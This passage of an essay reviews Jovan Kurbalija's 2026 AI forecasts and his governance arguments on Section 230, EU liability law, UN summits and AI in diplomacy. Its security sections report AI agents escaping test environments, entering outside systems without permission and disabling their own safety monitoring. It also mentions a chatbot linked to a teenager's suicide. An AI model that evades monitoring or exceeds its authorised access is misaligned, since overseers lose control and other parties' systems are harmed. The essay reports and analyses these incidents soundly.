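Kasirzadeh questions the division between present harms and extinction risk. She describes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which misinformation, loss of privacy, concentrated economic power and similar harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. On this view, Kurbalija is right to start with present harms but wrong to treat extinction as a separate subject.

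His claim that extinction dominates the debate was also out of date. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on and was using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

### Models that were supposed to stop improving

The webinar was mainly a set of forecasts, and by December 2026 there was enough evidence to check several of them. In his boldest forecast, Kurbalija said large language models were hitting a plateau (the automatic transcript has "platform") and were "not getting substantively better". He said more Nvidia chips would not bring better answers.

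Scepticism was reasonable at the time. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), which the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published five days after the webinar, listed promises that had failed in 2025, including Elon Musk's promise of chatbots smarter than humans and Sam Altman's promise of fully autonomous AI workers.

But the forecast was wrong by a wide margin. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

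Progress in mathematics was even faster. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate answers to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Models that only rearranged familiar text would not have produced these results.

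In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organisation METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

Kurbalija's remark about chips has proved a little more accurate than the rest. He suspected that adding hardware was not the main source of progress, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent gains. But Kurbalija concluded from this that progress would stall, and it did not. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

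The same results complicate his forecast that AI would become a commodity, something people buy without much caring who supplies it. On the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about half as high as Claude Fable 5.2, so customers with difficult work still had reason to choose carefully. He may be right about simpler work such as summaries and routine letters.

### Agents and the pace of adoption

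An AI agent is a system in which a model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Kurbalija left agents off his list of critical developments for 2026 and named commodity AI, bottom-up AI and open-source AI instead. He expected some good applications of agents but no revolution, because using them well means changing how organisations work, and people change slowly. As evidence, he said OpenAI and Anthropic were moving into consultancy to find out why customers did not use AI more.

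Consumers adopted agents without waiting for organisations to do so. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). In December OpenAI opened its own agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Agents were one of the year's main developments by ordinary standards, so this forecast failed too.

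Kurbalija's reason for the forecast has held up much better than the forecast itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that how fast AI has effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Unlike Kurbalija, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call AI transformative. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is consistent with METR's finding about well-specified tasks and the remaining failures on the Remote Labor Index.

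Productivity figures are consistent with slow adoption. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, near the bottom of its recent range, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). Many things affect productivity, and one quarter proves little, but an economy that had already reorganised around agents would probably show faster productivity growth. Kurbalija could have argued that adoption is slow without predicting a plateau, because if adoption is the bottleneck, models can keep improving for years while society changes slowly.

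### A bubble too big to burst

The moderator asked whether AI would fade like the metaverse and blockchain. Kurbalija thought the hype would have to slow, but AI would last because it automates language, the main tool of human communication. He was sure there was a bubble, citing Nvidia's market value of about $4.6 trillion (the transcript has "billion"), which he said exceeded Africa's combined GDP. He also cited data centres whose cost he said the technology could not justify.

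He nevertheless predicted that the bubble would prove "too big to burst", because pension funds had put so much money into companies like Nvidia that a crash could bring down the global economy. He expected many small bursts instead, with a few large companies absorbing the start-ups that failed.

The AI industry's size would make a crash more damaging, but it doesn't prevent one. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) takes the possibility seriously for this reason, and warns of severe consequences for the American economy and financial stability. The argument that size prevents a crash probably assumes a government rescue. Digital Watch's *Will the AI boom hold or collapse?* summarises an earlier analysis in which Kurbalija described a future where AI companies become "too big to fail" and governments protect them as they protected banks in 2008,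 though the bank rescues came after the crash had begun.

No general crash had come by early December 2026. AI investment helped the US economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, Axios (November 2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year to $17 billion, according to Fortune (November 2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million and had committed to about $895 billion in future spending.

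Kurbalija was therefore right about the year, but a bubble can last for several years before bursting. The revenue also weakens his reason for seeing a bubble, since customers were paying for something he thought had barely improved. Investors may still have overpaid, because the commitments are enormous and depend on continued growth.

His prediction of small bursts and takeovers is too vague to score because he gave no number or size, but it is a common expectation. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) finds that several of its scenarios imply consolidation, and advises India to require portable data and more than one supplier in government contracts. These requirements are close to the common standards Kurbalija wants for people who can't build their own AI.

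### American voters

Kurbalija's forecasts were most successful on politics. He used the term "geo-emotions" for differences in how populations feel about AI, and cited an Ipsos survey in which 38% of Americans were enthusiastic about it, compared with about 80% of Chinese. The American public was sceptical, while the AI industry was enthusiastic and had close ties to the administration. He thought this divide would be an important issue in the November elections, but probably not a decisive one.

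On 3 November, voters in 10 US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Kurbalija picked the right subject ten months ahead. However, the measures do not show whether AI changed anyone's choice of candidate, and some voters may dislike data centres but not object to chatbots.

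He was less accurate about the causes. In the webinar he blamed American scepticism partly on two or three years of doomsday scenarios. But Capital B (November 2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* that opponents of the data centres talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Years of talk about extinction had evidently not distracted these voters from the kind of present harms he wants people to discuss.

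### API connections and agents that misbehave

Kurbalija warned about the security risks of API connections, which also worry him at Diplo, and called the problem "completely under the radar". The written forecast, Digital Watch's *Weekly #244 Looking ahead* (2026), lists it as a security concern alongside cyberwarfare, terrorism and crime.

AI did make cyberattacks worse in 2026, but mostly by helping attackers break into ordinary systems faster, not in the way Kurbalija had warned about. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks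 it had seen. Kurbalija's warning remains sensible, since every connection has to be defended, but the year's attacks neither confirmed nor refuted it.

He did not foresee that AI agents themselves would cause security incidents. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. In some cases, agents got into outside systems without permission or weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring.

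These incidents fall into two of Kurbalija's risk categories. Unauthorised access is a cyber threat, which he classed as short-term. An agent that escapes its operator's control is a small version of the servant becoming the master, which he classed as long-term. Researchers who worry about extinction have long argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist interference that might stop it from reaching that goal. An agent that switches off its monitoring to finish a task resembles that prediction, although the damage in these incidents was far from catastrophic.

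OpenAI said the monitoring cases might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). Newport's interpretation of an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, fits Kurbalija's views. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are, and thinks the harm is entirely avoidable.

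Newport may be right about the scale of what comes next. But when Kurbalija asks whether the owners of AI will rule everyone else, he assumes the owners can control it. In these cases, OpenAI could not always control the agents it had built and was running.

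## Law, summits and the work of diplomats

Kurbalija thinks that when an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, or a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, the company behind it should be legally responsible, and that existing legal principles are enough to establish this. In *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* (CircleID, 2026), he blames the industry's present freedom on two events of 8 February 1996.

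### Barlow's declaration and Section 230

The American writer John Perry Barlow published his Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace in Davos that day, telling governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act in Washington on the same day. Section 230 of the act stops courts from treating internet platforms as the publishers of content that others supply.

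Kurbalija argues that the two events reinforced each other. Barlow encouraged people to think of the internet as a separate place, which made it seem reasonable to exempt internet companies from ordinary liability. The exemption helped a young industry grow, but it stayed in force after the companies became worth trillions of dollars. Kurbalija replies that there is no cyberspace, because every email and AI query travels through cables and servers under the jurisdiction of one of 193 countries. He wants to return to the older principle that those who create, operate and profit from a technology must answer for its foreseeable effects.

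He is right about the cables, but legal jurisdiction often doesn't help much in practice. The Serbian man who lost his YouTube channel lived under Serbian law, but his government could do nothing for him because the company was based abroad.

The history is also more complicated than the essay suggests. Barlow wrote his declaration to protest the same legislation that contained Section 230, because other parts of it made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down those parts in 1997. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. That ruling gave companies a reason to stop moderating, and Congress wrote Section 230 to remove it.

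### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot?

Kurbalija claims that Section 230 shields AI companies by the same logic that shields platforms, which is that "we are not the speakers, we are merely the conduit". This is the weakest part of his essay. The statute protects a company from being treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Users write the posts on a forum, but a language model generates its own text, so the company running it is probably at least partly responsible for creating it.

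If a chatbot searches the web and quotes a false accusation from a forum, the company can argue that the forum's user supplied it. The company can't make that argument if the model invented the accusation. A summary falls in between. American courts often ask whether a company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and changing "suspected" to "convicted" in a summary would probably count as a material contribution.

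Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not protect generative AI, though their opinion does not bind courts. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing that year, but the court did not rule on the point. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI explicitly, but the Senate did not pass it.

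A federal judge in Florida has applied to an AI company the kind of ordinary law that Kurbalija says such companies escape. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, and did not rely on Section 230. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. This early ruling by one trial court did not establish fault.

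Copyright is another exception, because Section 230 does not limit intellectual property claims. In his 2024 chapter on AI diplomacy in *AI Governance Ethics* (Stückelberger, Merchán Rocamora et al.), Kurbalija noted that writers, musicians and media companies had been suing AI developers since 2023.

His complaint about the burden of proof is stronger. Even if Section 230 were repealed, a victim would usually still have to show how a system caused the harm, while the company would hold the records and employ the people who understand them.

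The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does address it. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows a defect is likely. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm.

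The directive is close to what Kurbalija wants, though it would not help with everything on his list. It does not cover discrimination or injury to someone's reputation. Its preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so a company may argue that dangerous advice from a chatbot is information rather than a defect in the software. Courts will have to distinguish between the two.

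### The "law of the horse"

On law, Kurbalija relies on Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who argued in 1996 that the internet needed its own law no more than horses did. Easterbrook was talking mainly about legal education. A course on the "law of the horse" could collect cases about horse sales, kicks and veterinary care, but students would learn more from studying contracts and negligence in general. He also doubted that legislators understood new technology well enough to write good rules for it. He preferred clear rules, property rights and private bargaining, which fits poorly with Kurbalija's aim of restraining large companies.

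There is still a good case for starting with existing law. Courts can apply it to a new product immediately, and a rule against fraud still applies when the fraud involves new software. In his chapter for Stückelberger and colleagues, Kurbalija writes that Switzerland had adopted this approach under the name "technological neutrality". The Swiss government accepted that some laws might need updating but saw no need for special AI laws.

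Kurbalija's own comparisons support special legislation for AI. He points out that carmakers have to recall faulty cars and that drug companies are liable for their products. Legislatures wrote specific laws for cars and medicines because letting people sue after an accident was not enough. For example, a regulator examines a new drug before patients take it, which no general principle of negligence requires.

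*History of Diplomacy and Technology* (Kurbalija, 2025) gives another example. Incompatible wireless systems made the *Titanic* disaster of 1912 worse. Governments needed a law specific to radio, and they responded that year with a convention requiring radio systems to work with each other.

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, gave the best-known reply to Easterbrook in 1999. He argued that software controls what people can do online, much as law does, so lawmakers have to pay attention to its design. This applies even more to AI, because developers decide whether an agent keeps a log of its actions and whether a person can stop it. Without a log, a victim may never be able to prove what happened. The EU's AI Act requires automatic records and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those used in surgery, even if they have never harmed anyone.

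Kurbalija's principle could also create problems for bottom-up AI. A small organisation that adapts an open-weight model and offers it to the public is an operator, and perhaps a creator too. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into a product can be liable for it. Kurbalija does not explain how he would divide responsibility between a model's developer and the community that adapts it. Holding each responsible for the faults it could have prevented would be reasonable, but courts would need records from both to do so.

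### His test for international governance

In the January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija proposed judging all these laws and meetings by whether they help citizens, companies and communities deal with their digital concerns, including security, education and the protection of their knowledge. He thought governments were getting worse at giving this help. For 2026 he predicted "many events, discussions, but ultimately we won't be advancing", as Digital Watch recorded.

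He made some exceptions. He welcomed the UN's new convention on cybercrime, though he was not sure that UN discussions on security made anyone safer. He also defended the EU's right to regulate online content, though he was critical of other European technology rules. He asked what right American companies had to tell 80 million Germans that their laws on Nazi material were backward.

The test is useful because it doesn't count attendance figures or fine-sounding declarations, but it is less suitable for judging slow work. Few citizens notice a technical standard that lets their phone work abroad, and the diplomats who negotiated it could have shown them no results for years. The test would be fairer with a time limit, which Kurbalija does not give.

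### A summer of summits

Kurbalija uses "AI diplomacy" in his 2024 chapter to mean the negotiation of international rules. He is good at explaining what the participants stand to gain. He notes that OpenAI called for regulation but opposed a California bill that would have regulated AI, and that Nvidia encourages countries to build their own AI infrastructure because this sells more chips.

The chapter also compares three models for a new AI institution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses scientific evidence, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, and the physics laboratory CERN pools research. Kurbalija writes that people who worry most about safety tend to prefer the atomic agency model because the agency has verification powers.

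Governments have so far chosen a body closer to the climate panel. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel found, much as Kurbalija had argued for years, that the divide between countries depends on their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as on their access to it.

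Kurbalija was right to predict many events. Within about six weeks, G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in France, the United States held a summit on supply chains, three UN meetings on digital technology overlapped in Geneva, and China hosted its World AI Conference in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement at the Shanghai conference to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

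The most important of these meetings for Kurbalija's argument was the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Global Digital Compact had promised. It took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 to more than 4,200.

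The results were modest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". They thought participants broadly agreed that AI has promise as well as risks, that poorer countries need more investment and skills, that human rights (especially children's) need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. Delegations would probably not object to any of these points, and none of them gives the Serbian YouTuber a way to complain.

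The preparations showed more disagreement than the conclusions did. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the consultations to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Kurbalija's priorities are closer to the governments'. The United States sent a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

Some participants at a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised considered the Dialogue the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would come next. The UN has scheduled a second session for New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has so far authorised no further sessions.

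In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) describe the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other places for international cooperation are disappearing. This is the best defence of the Dialogue against Kurbalija's test, because a small state without an AI industry has few other chances to question states that have one. But *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) reports that people from civil society, universities, companies and international organisations who met straight afterwards wanted more openness about how the organisers shape the agenda, and concrete commitments such as red lines for AI.

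### What the EU can enforce

Kurbalija's pessimism fits the UN much better than the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

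The Commission may use these powers soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act, so the first big case may depend on whether the Act applies.

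Another European measure, which protects people from a specific harm, comes closer to passing Kurbalija's test. During the webinar, the moderator mentioned that people were using Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, to undress others in pictures. Less than a year later, on 2 December, an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

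The same package of amendments also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months in the case of software that screens job applicants. AI companies do not want to lose the EU's market, which gives the EU an advantage that most governments lack. Serbia, for example, could adopt an identical law and still have trouble getting an answer from Google.

These powers are also evidence against the "law of the horse" argument. Because legislators wrote a law about AI models, the Commission can inspect a model before an injured person goes to court.

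### AI in the diplomat's office

AI diplomacy also means using AI in diplomats' own work, and Kurbalija is much more optimistic about this. He thinks AI will take over a lot of report-writing and leave diplomats more time to negotiate. According to the webinar's session report, he said that it could "end bureaucratic diplomacy and return focus to real negotiation skills".

Kurbalija's history of diplomacy and technology describes three revolutions, caused by writing, electricity and digital technology. He examines how each affected the balance of power between states, the subjects they negotiated and the tools diplomats used. He writes that people predicted the end of diplomacy after the arrival of the printing press, the telegraph and radio, but diplomats adapted and kept representing their countries and seeking compromises. He expects the same with AI, which can process information and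 do the first analysis while people handle strategy and persuasion.

His account of the telegraph suggests a worse outcome. When couriers took weeks, an ambassador had to make decisions alone. After the telegraph arrived, Kurbalija writes, the ambassador was at "the end of the wire", waiting for instructions. Faster communication moved power to the capital. AI could move more power there if a ministry used it to follow a negotiation sentence by sentence and send corrections. Diplomats would write fewer reports but have less freedom to negotiate.

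Kurbalija also seems to underestimate what people learn from writing reports. A junior diplomat who summarises a long meeting has to work out which remarks mattered and which delegation quietly changed its position. Those are negotiating skills, and if AI writes the summary, the ministry needs to teach them some other way.

Duberry (2023), in *AI Diplomacy*, raises this worry about lost skills and two others. One is secrecy, because a ministry that wants a system to learn from its past cables has to digitize them, and attackers can then steal them. The other is that diplomats often cannot tell how a system reached its advice or whose interests influenced it. Duberry compares using a foreign or commercial system in negotiations to letting an unchecked participant into the room.

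Local AI would answer part of the first objection, since the cables would stay on the ministry's own server. It would do less for the second, because a ministry can inspect its own documents and instructions but cannot easily find out why a downloaded model rates one compromise above another. This matters much more when the system ranks possible concessions, a use that Duberry also expects, than when it translates a visa form.

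Kurbalija warned in an interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Kurbalija*, that broadcasting negotiations can destroy the privacy and trust that compromise requires, because diplomacy "needs space to breathe". Automatic transcription carries a similar risk, since a delegate may not suggest an unofficial concession if software is recording every word, even if the recording stays in the building.

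Foreign ministries have started using these tools. The US State Department introduced an internal chatbot, StateChat, in 2024 for tasks such as drafting, translating and summarising. The same year, Ukraine's foreign ministry presented an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, whose statements were written by human staff. Both examples show that ministries will delegate routine work. They do not yet show whether diplomats then spend more time negotiating, as Kurbalija forecasts, or simply produce more documents.

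### Training and his plans for Geneva

Kurbalija proposes better training to counter the risk of lost skills. In *How to train diplomats for the AI era?*, he keeps traditional foundations such as academic study, languages and negotiation, and adds several methods that Diplo has tried. Senior officials get briefings of 60 to 90 minutes on how AI works. Students negotiate imaginary AI agreements, and some learn about AI on a walk through Geneva's botanical garden. Diplo also ran a course on thinking about the future just before negotiations on the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement, so that diplomats could use what they learned immediately.

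The simulations are probably the most valuable of these, because they give students practice in the skill Kurbalija expects to become more important. He says the walks have proved effective but gives no test results. Diplo could have some students use AI to prepare for a mock negotiation and others prepare without it, then compare how the two groups negotiate unaided.

Kurbalija recommends that Geneva's international organisations learn by doing, through courses like Diplo's AI Apprenticeship. At an event described in Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI*, he urged them to stop waiting for mandates and budgets before experimenting. He said an organisation may need a year or more to fit AI into its work. Diplo had annotated half a million UN documents to make its system more useful.

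One participant asked why an organisation should use outside tools that store sensitive data when it could build a model in-house. The group thought the technical work was easy and cheap, but that committees and consultants could delay it for a long time. Kurbalija's impatience is understandable, though some of those committees exist to protect refugees' files or patients' records. Staff could safely start with published documents while the committees consider the rest.

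They would also need to check what the systems produce. DiploAI's links to its sources make this easier, but someone still has to read each source. Diplo's own automatic reports have attributed remarks to the wrong people, which shows why a ministry should not skip this step.

Geneva's strongest claim to a role in AI governance is its place in technical standards. As Kurbalija points out in his 2024 chapter, the city hosts the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. He wants common standards for switching between AI providers. These could start with a shared format for an assistant's documents, annotations and instructions. Users of a closed commercial model still could not take the model with them, so the assistant might behave differently after the switch.

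Kurbalija admits that Diplo cannot impose such standards on OpenAI or Anthropic. Geneva's standards bodies cannot either, because companies generally choose whether to follow their standards. A company with captive customers has little reason to make leaving easy. Governments could require portability by law or refuse to buy systems without it. They can discuss this at the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported the dates during the July Dialogue.
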